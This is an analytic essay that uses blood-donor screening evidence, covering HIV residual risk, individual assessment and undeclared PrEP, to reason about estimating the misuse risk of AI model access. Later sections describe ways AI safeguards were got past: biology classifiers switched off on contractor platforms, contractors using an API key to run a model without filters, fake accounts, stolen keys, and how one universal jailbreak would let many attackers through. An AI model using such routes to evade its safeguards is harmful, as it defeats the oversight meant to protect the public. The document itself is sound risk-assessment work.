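Only two of the 14 studies used validated models. The review rated three studies at high risk of bias and found that three had methods others could not reproduce, because they were poorly described or unsuitable. The models covered little besides HIV. One included hepatitis B, and none included hepatitis C or syphilis. All described high-income countries with sensitive tests and relatively little HIV, so their results don't apply to places where many people are infected without knowing it.

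In 2016, researchers compared the predictions of six models, published between 2003 and 2013, with what happened after Australia, Canada and the UK adopted exclusions of five years or 12 months. All six had predicted a larger increase in HIV-positive male donors than the blood services later saw. Mosselmans and colleagues suggest that more recent models may have produced similar overestimates because the modellers had not allowed for PrEP, which reduced new infections among MSM.

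This record suggests that the models tend to overestimate risk, though six overestimates don't guarantee that the next model will also be too high. Compliance is especially uncertain. Donors may answer more honestly under a rule they consider fair, which would lower the risk, but those who ignored the old rule may also ignore the new one.

### Results from the United States

Several countries have compared infections in donors before and after introducing individual assessment. Some of these comparisons provide much stronger evidence than others.

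| Country | Comparison | Donations | HIV findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 months before and 15 months after | 18.2 million in total | Stable share of donations testing positive |
| Canada | 18 months before and 14 to 18 months after | 2.9 million in total | Four positive donations before, four after |
| United Kingdom | Annual monitoring since the 2021 change | 1.8 million in 2024 | Newly infected repeat donors: two in 2023, six in 2024, at most one in 2025 |
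| Brazil | Before and after mid-2020 | About 1.68 million in total | 853 infected donors, 95 of them recently infected; no sign of higher residual risk |

AABB's *No Change in HIV Prevalence in Blood Collections Following Implementation of IDA* (2025) reports the largest comparison, in which Emilya Huseynova of the American Red Cross and her colleagues used data from four large American blood collectors to compare infection rates before and after the rule change. Overall, HIV and hepatitis B rates remained stable, and hepatitis C fell slightly, from 10.23 to 8.99 per 100,000 donations. Syphilis rose from 35.43 to 45.20 per 100,000, which Huseynova considered consistent with its spread in the general population. HIV became slightly more common in some groups, including donors aged 25 to 54 and Hispanic or Latino donors, and she recommended further monitoring.

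Vitalant, one of the four collectors, had already published similar results from its own donors for one year before and one year after the change. According to AABB's *No Increase in Transfusion-Transmitted HIV or Hepatitis B Following Implementation of IDA* (2024), about 2 percent of donors reported a new sexual partner or more than one, but under the new questions Vitalant deferred only 0.08 percent of women and 0.10 percent of men for having had anal sex with such a partner.

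Huseynova's study measured *prevalence*, the share of donations that test positive. Many of those donations come from first-time donors who may have caught the virus years earlier, but the residual risk depends on *incidence*, the rate of new infections. Incidence could rise while overall prevalence stayed almost unchanged, at least for a while. Huseynova said that estimating incidence would require longer monitoring.

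The Transfusion Transmissible Infections Monitoring System (TTIMS), a national system that the FDA helped to set up, provides some indirect evidence about recent infections. Eduard Grebe of the Vitalant Research Institute used it to look for test-seeking. If more people were giving blood soon after a risky encounter, infected first-time donors should on average have caught HIV more recently. AABB's *TTIMS Data Confirm No Increased Risk of Transfusion-Transmission of HIV* (2025) reports that the average time since infection instead grew as the rules loosened over several years. This makes the formula's assumption about the timing of donations more credible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 2023 questions, because the rules had also changed earlier.

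TTIMS has produced good estimates of incidence, but only for the period before the change. *Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study that ended in September 2023 and covered about 60 percent of the American blood supply. The estimated HIV risk fell from 0.45 per million donations under the 12-month rule to 0.23 under the three-month rule. (The figures used earlier to illustrate the formula come from the same study but are lower, probably because they describe repeat donors only.) Both rules excluded sexually active MSM, so the fall doesn't show how well individual questions work, but the estimates provide a baseline for judging them.

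### Four cases before and four after

Canada's result looks like strong evidence that the risk did not change. Goldman, Lewin and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of sexual risk behavior donor screening in Canada*, found four HIV-positive donations among 1,492,355 before the rule change and four among 1,447,772 after it.

But with only eight cases, the study could have detected a very large increase but not a modest change in either direction. By a standard statistical calculation, these counts are compatible with anything from a four-fifths fall in the true rate to a fivefold rise. The 300 percent increase predicted by the Canadian model lies within that range, although the model concerned infections that the tests would miss, not those they catch.

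The longer Canadian record is also inconclusive. Canadian Blood Services, which serves the country outside Quebec, found seven HIV-positive blood donations and one HIV-positive donation of plasma for manufacturing between the rule change in September 2022 and the end of 2024. O'Brien (2025), in *Surveillance Report*, describes the rate as similar to the earlier one but says a longer observation period is needed to see whether it has changed.

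O'Brien estimates the residual risk of HIV at 1 in 13.2 million donations, using data from 2022 to 2024. The estimate under the three-month rule was 1 in 19.9 million. The newer estimate of risk is about 50 percent higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the older one, from 1 in 2.7 million to 1 in 1,668 million, is too wide to show that the risk rose. The newer estimate also includes some months from before the change.

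A stable HIV rate also does not prove that the new questions screened out the people they were meant to. Before the change, 0.86 percent of Canadian donors reported in anonymous surveys that they had had anal sex with a new partner or multiple partners, and most of them were eligible to donate. After the change, 0.76 percent still reported this, although the service should have deferred all of them. Perhaps the blood stayed safe because few of these donors had HIV and the tests caught those who did.

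### A doubling in the UK, and a fall

In the UK, six repeat donors in 2024 had caught HIV within a year of an earlier negative test, up from two in 2023. The estimated residual risk doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 per million donations. On their own, those figures could suggest that the new questions had failed.

The details don't support that conclusion. Three of the six donors were women, and only two reported sex between men. One of them had not disclosed behaviour that made him ineligible, and the other was eligible under the questions. The remaining four reported sex between men and women, including a woman whose infection was so recent that only the nucleic acid test detected it. NHS Blood and Transplant suggests that the increase may reflect a decline in HIV testing among heterosexuals since the pandemic. The confidence intervals also overlap, at 0.01 to 0.08 per million for the earlier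 estimate and 0.04 to 0.28 for the later one.

In 2025, only one repeat donor showed evidence of recent infection with HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C. The service now expects its tests to miss one HIV-infected donation every eight years, compared with its previous estimate of one every six years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Epidemiology Unit* (2026) states that the 2021 changes "have not impacted on blood safety", although syphilis has risen among first-time donors and a few infected donors had not declared that they were taking PrEP.

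By the end of 2024, the service had found no patient infected as a result of the new rules. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because infections would be rare even if the risk were 0.10 per million. At that risk, the UK would expect to release about one infected unit every six years, and at half that risk, about one every 12 years. In both cases, it would most likely have seen no infections in the first three and a half years.

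Investigators also can't always find out whether a patient caught an infection from donated blood. In 2024, investigators in England traced the earlier donations of 11 donors newly found to have infections of various kinds. They identified 22 patients who had received the blood, but 15 had died without being tested. The other seven were tested, and no transmission had been found by the time of the report, with three investigations still open.

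### Brazil has more infections to count

Brazil changed its rules by law in mid-2020, without a prior risk assessment. Its policy is broader than the American one because it defers anyone with a new partner, several partners or overlapping relationships, whatever kind of sex they have. Carolina Miranda of the Federal University of Minas Gerais and her colleagues studied donors in five cities before and after the change. AABB's *Brazilian Data Confirm IDA Not Associated With Increased HIV Risk* (2025) reports that they found no evidence of an increase in residual risk.

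Miranda had 95 recent infections to analyze, far more than the Canadians had. If the cases were divided about evenly between two periods of similar size, an increase of around 50 percent would probably have been visible. Brazil's result is therefore more informative about new infections than Canada's, even though it comes from fewer donations. But Brazil's questions were stricter, so its result can't show that the American or Canadian questions would work equally well there.

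HIV was already much more common among Brazilian donors before the change. *Risk factors associated with HIV infection in four large Brazilian blood centers* cites an earlier estimate of 5.46 infected units per million transfused, compared with 0.04 in Canada. That difference is more than 100 times the increase that the Canadian model predicted from individual assessment. Miranda suggested that untruthful answers from donors and a lack of donor education may contribute to Brazil's high rate, and that addressing these might improve safety more than changing the eligibility rules.

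## Can the remaining risk of AI access be calculated in the same way?

Blood services estimate residual risk from two quantities they can measure, the rate of new infections among donors and the length of the window period. An AI company can write a formula of the same kind, but it has six terms:

Expected harm = applicants × base rate × share of attackers who pass screening × share of those who get past the classifiers × chance that the AI's help makes their attack succeed × damage from one success

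The fifth term is the uplift, so it covers only attacks that would have failed without the model. An extortionist who could have broken in just as easily with other tools adds nothing to it, even if he used Claude extensively.

### What companies can measure

A company knows how many people apply and can measure how often its filters trigger. When Fable 5 launched in June, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

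The rate at which filters miss attacks is much harder to measure, because a successful evasion looks like ordinary use unless something else reveals it. Companies therefore test their filters by attacking them, but these tests cover only the techniques the testers thought of. Anthropic's figure of more than 99 percent for its new classifier, for example, was for a single jailbreak. The share of attackers who get through identity checks is just as hard to measure.

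The base rate of misuse is even harder to calculate. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted over nine months, including biological misuse. But the report covers only the most notable cases that Anthropic detected, so dividing their number by the number of users would not give the base rate.

The closest thing to a measurement of this risk comes from a mistake at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything they had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from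 red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous answers on purpose. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

If nobody among 50,000 people was trying to build a biological weapon, the true rate in such a group is probably below 6 in 100,000. Statisticians get this 95 percent limit by dividing three by the number of people observed. This figure constrains one term of the formula, but only if the review missed nobody. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer. His transcripts would have looked much like his colleagues', and staff read fewer than one in ten of those. Contractors may also differ from the people who would apply for a model with fewer safeguards.

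Multiplying the estimates for each layer can understate the risk, even when each estimate is good. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled enough to beat both the screening and the classifiers, and the other half can beat neither. Tested separately, each layer stops half of them. Multiplying the two results implies that a quarter get through, but half actually do. The layers can also share a fault. On the contractor platforms, one internal setting switched off both the blocking and the logging that was meant to catch what the blocking missed.

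Perhaps for these reasons, Anthropic publishes its biological risk ratings as words, such as "low", instead of numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, notes that the biological threat model is less formalized than the one for misaligned AI. After finding the gap in its filters, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also concluded that other undiscovered faults of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

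### An invented comparison

A company can still use the formula to compare two access rules, because terms that are the same under both cancel out. If admitted attackers are equally dangerous under either rule, only the numbers of false admissions and false exclusions matter.

Suppose 100,000 people apply and ten of them are malicious. Individual screening stops nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 5 percent of everybody else, or about 5,000 people. A category rule would instead refuse 20 percent of applicants, including five of the malicious ones.

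| Rule | Attackers admitted | Harmless people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Individual screening, before attackers adapt | 1 | about 5,000 |
| Category rule | 5 | 19,995 |
| Individual screening, after attackers adapt | 7 | about 5,000 |

At first, individual screening admits fewer attackers and refuses fewer harmless people, so it is the better choice however harmful an attack would be. Then the attackers learn what the reviewers look for, and screening stops only three of them. The category rule now admits two fewer attackers than screening but refuses about 15,000 more harmless people. It is the better choice only if admitting one attacker does more harm than refusing about 7,500 harmless people.

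Whether it does depends on the later terms of the formula. If one admitted attacker in ten gets past the classifiers, and one in 50 of those succeeds only because of the model's help, a false admission leads to 0.002 successful attacks on average. For the rule to break even, a successful attack would then have to do as much harm as 3.75 million false exclusions, or $375 million if refusing a harmless person costs $100 in lost work. Most extortion does far less damage, while a pandemic would do far more. The same category rule could therefore be worthwhile for virology but not for cybersecurity. Weaker classifiers would also strengthen the case for it. If every admitted attacker got past them, the break-even figure would drop to $37.5 million.

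The example assumes that attackers adapt to the screening but not to the category rule, which favors the category rule. If two of the five attackers covered by the rule opened accounts through another country, the rule would stop only three, the same number as screening, while refusing four times as many harmless people. However, the attackers who beat a careful identity check may be more capable than average, in which case counting attackers understates the danger of relying on screening.

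### How much does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Researchers have measured the uplift term directly, but only for novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

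Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that carries genes into cells. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

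Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Among AI users, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but the difference could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of AI users than of the other group got that far. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

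The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, they had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

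The formula requires the difference between the two groups' success rates, but the pooled estimate for the three central tasks is a ratio, 1.32. Applied to the internet group's success rate of 6.6 percent, it implies about two extra successes per hundred novices, though anything from two fewer to nine more would fit the data. This is far from an estimate of the chance of making a weapon, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, the study may understate how much AI can help, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

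AI seems to help much more with work done on a computer. In a 2026 study described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biosecurity tasks that involved no physical work. The paper cautions against directly comparing figures from different studies, since they measure different things.

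They also expect uplift to vary with the attacker. A lone amateur gains information but still has to do the laboratory work, while an organized group can divide the required skills among its members and use the same information. A state gains less in relative terms because it already has experts, yet a small improvement to a large weapons program could matter more than a large one to an amateur's efforts. A careful calculation would therefore apply the formula separately to each type of attacker and add up the results, but the Hong trial helps with the calculation for only one type.

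The novices were held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined individual can sometimes acquire such skills, but finding out how often would require a trial. The Hong participants were paid by the hour and may have been less determined.

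### Assessments of newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. For newer ones, most of the public evidence comes from the developers' own assessments, which sort models by the thresholds they reach and don't estimate a probability of success.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also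 places that model below CB-2, citing several of the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold.

The wording of the higher threshold has changed too. The Next Web reports that it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers develop novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic's recent models might have crossed the old threshold.

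Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November, by giving teams difficult scientific problems and having graders score their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

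These figures show that the model saves experts a great deal of time in planning. They can't be used to estimate the uplift term, because there was no comparison group and nobody tried to carry out the plans. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but is not convinced that this method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, raises a related concern about relying on exercises with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers knew of dated from May.

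### Where the comparison with blood breaks down

King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not try to deceive an experimenter as a cybersecurity opponent might. A virus in donated blood doesn't change its behaviour because the laboratory bought a new test, so last year's infection rate is a fair guide to this year's if donors and rules stay much the same. An AI company's record of stopping attackers is a poorer guide, because attackers drop the methods that failed and share the ones that worked. The terms of the formula also affect each other. Stricter screening might discourage some attackers from applying, which would lower the base rate, and lead others to steal an approved user's account.

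Blood services also know how long their test can miss a new infection, about nine days for HIV, and that figure applies to every donor. A safeguard classifier has no comparable figure because its miss rate depends on who is trying to fool it. A laboratory can confirm a positive blood test with a second test, but a company often can't confirm the purpose of a flagged conversation, as with the users Anthropic cut off over suspicious biology research.

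Failures of AI safeguards also tend to happen together. Missing one donor in the window period doesn't make the test more likely to miss the next, but a universal jailbreak would help every attacker who learned of it. In the invented example, each of the seven admitted attackers has a one in ten chance of getting past the classifiers. If those chances are independent, the probability that all seven get through is one in ten million. If they all depend on the same jailbreak becoming public, it is one in ten. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, because an average of 0.7 attackers get through either way.

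The last term, severity, is the hardest to estimate. An infected donation can harm only a few patients, so blood services can learn a lot by counting infected units. But suppose one admitted AI user in 10,000 will cause $1 billion of damage and the others none. The true average is $100,000 per user, but a company that admits 1,000 people has a 90 percent chance of seeing no damage, in which case an estimate based on its records would be zero.

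There are too few past cases to calculate a probability from. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to use biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, despite a budget in the millions of dollars. In 2017, two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for medical research, at a cost of $100,000. The first case suggests that money and intent are not enough, and the second that the cost has fallen a long way for people with the right skills.

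A guess about severity can also be too high. Assuming that an attack could kill hundreds of millions of people makes almost any restriction look worthwhile, however unlikely the attack and however many scientists lose access. Anthropic used a mild form of this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Two months later, after learning to separate more of the harmless questions from the dangerous ones, it loosened the filters without needing to change its estimate of the possible catastrophe.

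### What logs and layers can still show

The blood formula also has gaps, but blood services still find it useful. An AI company could estimate the parts it can observe and set bounds on the rest. If it doesn't know what share of attackers get past its classifiers, it can assume that all of them do and calculate the largest number of attackers who could be misusing the model.

AI companies also have an advantage over blood services because they can keep a record of everything a user does. Anthropic used a model to search 11 months of contractors' conversations, most of which took place before that model existed, and it could search them again with a better model. It could also test its screening by submitting false applications.

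Separate sources of information can even be used to estimate roughly what both have missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a company's automated flags find 20 abusive accounts, and outside tips identify ten, five of which the flags had already caught. The flags then seem to catch about half of all abuse, which suggests a total of 40 accounts, 15 of them still unknown. Outside tips do reveal abuse that internal systems miss. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which ran without its biology filters for about two weeks of that time.

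The method works only if the two sources are independent, and careful attackers would probably go undetected by both. It also requires logs that are switched on and kept. These estimates are therefore most useful for common, moderate misuse, such as fraud or routine hacking, where a company sees enough cases to count. For a biological attack, they can indicate whether a particular safeguard is getting better or worse. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend measuring uplift in parts, with separate results for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from mistakes.

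### How should a company spread its checks?

Companies have too few reviewers to examine every user closely, so they must decide whom to check and how often. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press showed that, under certain conditions, a group with nine times the risk should get only three times the checks. Under those conditions, giving the group nine times the checks is no better than choosing people at random.

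Press imagined a security checkpoint that screens a large population for one attacker. It picks people at random, can be more likely to pick some than others, and keeps no record of whom it has already checked. Each person has a probability p of being the attacker and a probability q of being picked in any one check. If that person is the attacker, finding them takes 1/q checks on average. The expected number of checks needed to find the attacker is therefore the sum of p/q over everyone in the population.

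If the checkpoint picks people in proportion to their risk, q equals p and every term in the sum is 1, so the total is the number of people. Picking everyone with equal probability gives the same total. The sum is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of p. Heavy profiling does badly because the checkpoint repeatedly picks the same high-risk people, nearly all of whom are innocent and have already been checked.

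Take 1,000 users, of whom 100 belong to a group whose members are each nine times as likely as the others to be the attacker:

| How the checkpoint chooses | Share of checks that fall on the group | Average checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally likely | 10% | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 25% | 800 |
| Each person once, highest risk first | The first 100 checks | about 300 |

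The strategy in the bottom row requires a record of past checks and performs much better than the others. Press calls it the authoritarian strategy because a government would have to rank its whole population by suspicion. But an AI company keeps records of its applicants and examines each one once, when they apply, so his result has little bearing on the decision to admit them.

*The mathematics of profiling* (2012), a blog post, makes a similar objection about airports. A hijacker needs to get through security only once, so there are no wasted repeat searches to avoid, and the best plan is to search the passengers with the riskiest tickets. The result applies much better to a smuggler who flies every month.

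It also fits the monitoring of approved users. Reviewers have to keep checking the same people because one harmless conversation doesn't rule out later misuse. They may also fail to recognize a harmful conversation when they read it. Press found that when checks can miss the attacker, even the best strategy that keeps records has to repeat checks, and the square-root rule comes closer to matching its performance.

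The rule still depends on accurate estimates of each group's risk, and attackers can exploit errors in those estimates or recruit someone from a group that gets little attention. But it leaves no group entirely unchecked, whereas a category restriction does nothing about attackers outside the category. UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010) presents Press's later work as a reason to abandon racial profiling altogether. The mathematics alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a weak profile based on accurate risks works better than random choice.

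Less intuitively, Press's rule for imperfect checks also calls for more checks where reviewers are worse at recognizing misuse. If two groups of users are equally risky, but a reviewer is only a quarter as likely to recognize misuse in one of them, perhaps because the reviewer reads that group's language poorly, that group should get twice as many checks.

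## Do questionnaires and identity checks identify the right people?

A screening question can fail to identify dangerous users because people misunderstand it, because they lie, or because even a true answer doesn't predict harm. Clearer wording reduces only the misunderstanding. Blood services have studied these problems for years, partly because they can compare donors' answers with laboratory tests of their blood.

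### What counts as sex?

Before Canada adopted individual assessment in 2022, its blood donor questionnaire asked men, "in the last 3 months, have you had sex with a man?" Until 2019, the period was 12 months. The rule covered oral and anal sex, but the questionnaire did not define "sex". *Willingness and eligibility to donate blood under 12-month and 3-month deferral policies* (Brennan, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2018 survey of gay, bisexual and other men who have sex with men in Ontario. Of the 432 respondents who answered a question about the definition, only 34 (7.9 percent) correctly included oral and anal sex and left out other genital contact.

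A man who thought that only anal sex counted might have given blood when the rule excluded him, while one who counted any sexual touching might have stayed away unnecessarily. The 7.9 percent figure probably overstates the problem, because many men with the wrong definition would still have given the right answer. But uncertainty did keep some harmless donors away. Brennan and colleagues asked 31 men who wanted to give blood, and would have qualified under the three-month rule, why they had not done so. Fourteen said they didn't know whether they were eligible.

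Other donors understand the question but answer it falsely, often because they trust their own judgement of the risk. According to *Perceptions of donor screening*, more than 15 percent of donors thought it was acceptable not to tell the truth if they believed their blood was safe. About a fifth were not convinced that the questions made blood safer. Donors comply poorly with rules about common things that seem harmless, such as tattoos and piercings. Donors in France also comply poorly with the rule that anyone with more than one sexual partner in the past four months must wait to give blood.

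Some donors hide much more serious risks. *HIV antiretroviral therapy and prevention use in US blood donors* (2020) reports that laboratories found HIV drugs in 46 of 299 American donations that tested positive for the virus. People taking these drugs usually know they are infected.

A truthful answer can also be a poor guide to risk. UK blood services refuse anyone who has ever had syphilis, so a man who truthfully says he was cured 20 years ago can't donate. Debrah, Reynolds and colleagues acknowledge in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England* (2026) that a past infection alone may not reflect recent high-risk behaviour. The questions can also clear a donor who is infected. One of the repeat donors in the UK who caught HIV before giving blood in 2024 was eligible under the new questions.

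### Undeclared PrEP in England

Debrah and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many donors were taking PrEP, which can delay the detection of HIV, without declaring it. People in England must wait three months after stopping PrEP before they give blood. The researchers focused on men whose donations showed signs of current or past syphilis, because they expected PrEP use to be more common in this group. They retrieved stored plasma from 84 of the 110 such men in 2023 and tested it for the two drugs in the standard PrEP pill.

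Six of the 84 samples (7.1 percent) contained both drugs. Neither drug appeared in any of the 150 comparison samples, which came from randomly chosen first-time donors without syphilis. The drug levels suggested that one of the six men had taken a pill within about a day of donating and the other five within two or three days. Three of the six should not have donated even if they had not been taking PrEP. Two had not declared an earlier syphilis diagnosis, and one had not disclosed several new male partners.

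Combining these results with two earlier studies allowed a comparison of donors before and after the UK introduced individual assessment in mid-2021.

| | Before individual assessment | After |
|---|---|---|
| PrEP found in men with syphilis | 10 of 169 (5.9%) | 10 of 141 (7.1%) |
| PrEP found in MSM with syphilis | 7 of 58 (12%) | 4 of 75 (5.3%) |
| MSM donors with syphilis, over three and a half years | 68 | 170 |
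| Those infected within the previous two years | 23 | 54 |

The increase from 5.9 to 7.1 percent could easily be due to chance. With one fewer PrEP user in the second period, the figure would have been 6.4 percent. The share fell among MSM, though those numbers are also small. (The study's totals for men tested are slightly inconsistent, with 280 in one count and 310 in another.) These results don't suggest that individual assessment made donors more likely to hide PrEP use, but they do show that some donors hid it in both periods.

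The rate of syphilis among donors rose from 4.09 per 100,000 donations in 2018 to 10.32 in 2024. Some of that increase probably came from the new rules, which let more men who have sex with men donate, a group with high rates of syphilis. But the rate had already reached 7.33 in the first half of 2021, before the rules changed, and syphilis was spreading in the wider population as well. The screening test also detects antibodies that remain after treatment, so many of the donors who tested positive had old infections.

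Debrah and colleagues describe their finding as frequent non-compliance, which is fair for men with syphilis, but these men are a tiny and unusual group of donors. If 7.1 percent of all 110 men had taken PrEP, they would account for about eight of England's 1.5 million donations that year. The study's comparison group of 150 donors is too small to show much about how many other donors take PrEP. In the American study of HIV drugs, 0.6 percent of first-time male donors aged 18 to 45 (9 of 1,494) had taken PrEP. At that rate, a sample of 150 would contain no PrEP users about 40 percent of the time. Debrah and colleagues also don't report how many of their 150 were men.

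The true rate among men with syphilis could be higher than 7.1 percent, because the test detects only pills taken in the past five days, while the rule covers three months, and the test doesn't cover injected PrEP. But the same drugs are used to treat HIV and to prevent infection after a possible exposure, so a positive result doesn't prove that someone was taking PrEP.

A blood sample also can't show why a donor failed to mention a drug. Debrah and colleagues attribute the problem to gaps in donor education and suggest a short checklist for people to complete before they come in to donate. The checklist would help men who didn't know the rule, but it would do little for men who knew it and thought PrEP made their blood safer, or who didn't want to discuss their sex lives with a nurse.

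### Can a laboratory check what donors say?

The chemical analysis used in England is too expensive for routine screening. *Performance of a whole blood immunoassay for tenofovir detection* (Buccheri, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an antibody-based test for tenofovir, one of the drugs in PrEP pills. The study included 1,548 sexually active MSM in eight American cities who were interested in giving blood. Of these, 48 percent said they were taking PrEP pills.

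Blood testing usually confirmed men's reports that they were taking PrEP. Using whole blood, the test identified 95 percent of the men who reported PrEP use, and it worked well for up to 14 days after the last dose. Using plasma, the liquid part of the blood, it identified 88 percent.

The results for the other men were less clear. Among those who said they were not taking PrEP, the whole-blood test was negative for 80 percent (its specificity) and positive for 20 percent. Some of these positive results were probably false alarms, but others may have come from men who had taken PrEP and not reported it. The study can't fully separate the two, because it used the men's own reports to judge the test.

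Suppose a blood service used this test on 10,000 first-time male donors and 0.6 percent of them were taking PrEP, as in the earlier American study. The test would identify 57 of the 60 users, but it would also flag 1,988 of the other 9,940 men, or about 35 for every user it identified. The low base rate causes the same difficulty as in screening for attackers. The blood service could reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but it would then miss more users. It could also pay to confirm each positive with the more expensive analysis.

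A laboratory could still use the test to measure how honest donors are as a group, without consequences for any individual donor. Occasional testing might also encourage honesty if donors knew about it.

### Do fairer rules make people more honest?

Supporters of individual assessment hoped that blood donors would answer more truthfully if they considered the questions fair. The evidence for this is limited. Gahan and colleagues asked Australian men who have sex with men whether they would answer honestly if eligibility depended on their sexual behaviour instead of how recently they had had sex with a man. About 71 percent said yes and only 3 percent said no, but 26 percent didn't know or gave no answer. The question was also hypothetical, and someone willing to mislead a blood service might also mislead a researcher.

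Privacy may matter as much as fairness. About three quarters of the men in that survey were willing to answer detailed questions in a confidential interview, compared with 44 percent of those who had not told anyone that they had sex with men. A gender-neutral questionnaire doesn't require such a man to say that he has sex with men, but he may still have to tell a stranger about new partners and anal sex.

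Studies of actual behaviour show no clear improvement in honesty. In an anonymous survey, some Canadian donors reported sexual behaviour that the new questions should have caught. Undeclared PrEP use among men with syphilis in England stayed about the same. But neither result is a proper test of honesty, because the donor population changed along with the rules. A man who lied to donate under the old rule might now be eligible and have nothing to hide, and a newly eligible man might be hiding something else. Greater honesty is therefore not yet a sound argument for fairer questions, though there is also no sign that honesty collapsed.

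### What an identity check proves

An AI company that checks a passport against a live selfie learns at best that the person is real and matches the document. It doesn't learn what that person wants to do. Similarly, a blood service that relied on such a check would confirm donors' names without asking about their health.

Asking people why they want access only partly fills the gap. Companies that make DNA to order have more experience with this than AI companies. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, report that customers asked to explain an order often write only "research purposes". Detailed answers can also be hard to judge, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about the legitimate uses of another. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess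 orders connected with several organisms and came away with more sympathy for professional screeners.

An identity check could have helped in some known cases of account misuse more than in others. It could have obstructed the operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, who, according to Anthropic, used thousands of fake accounts. It would have done much less to stop the political hacker, who used keys stolen from real customers, or the outsiders who reached Mythos after a data breach. The contractors who misused an API key and the undergraduates in the espionage operation were real people, so a passport check alone would probably have cleared them.

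These cases were found because somebody noticed them, so they can't show what share of verified accounts are in the wrong hands. They do suggest that companies have to protect approved accounts as carefully as they check applicants. OpenAI, for example, makes users with its strictest login settings wait 48 hours to recover an account, even if they have a valid recovery key. The delay gives the real owner time to notice an attempted takeover.

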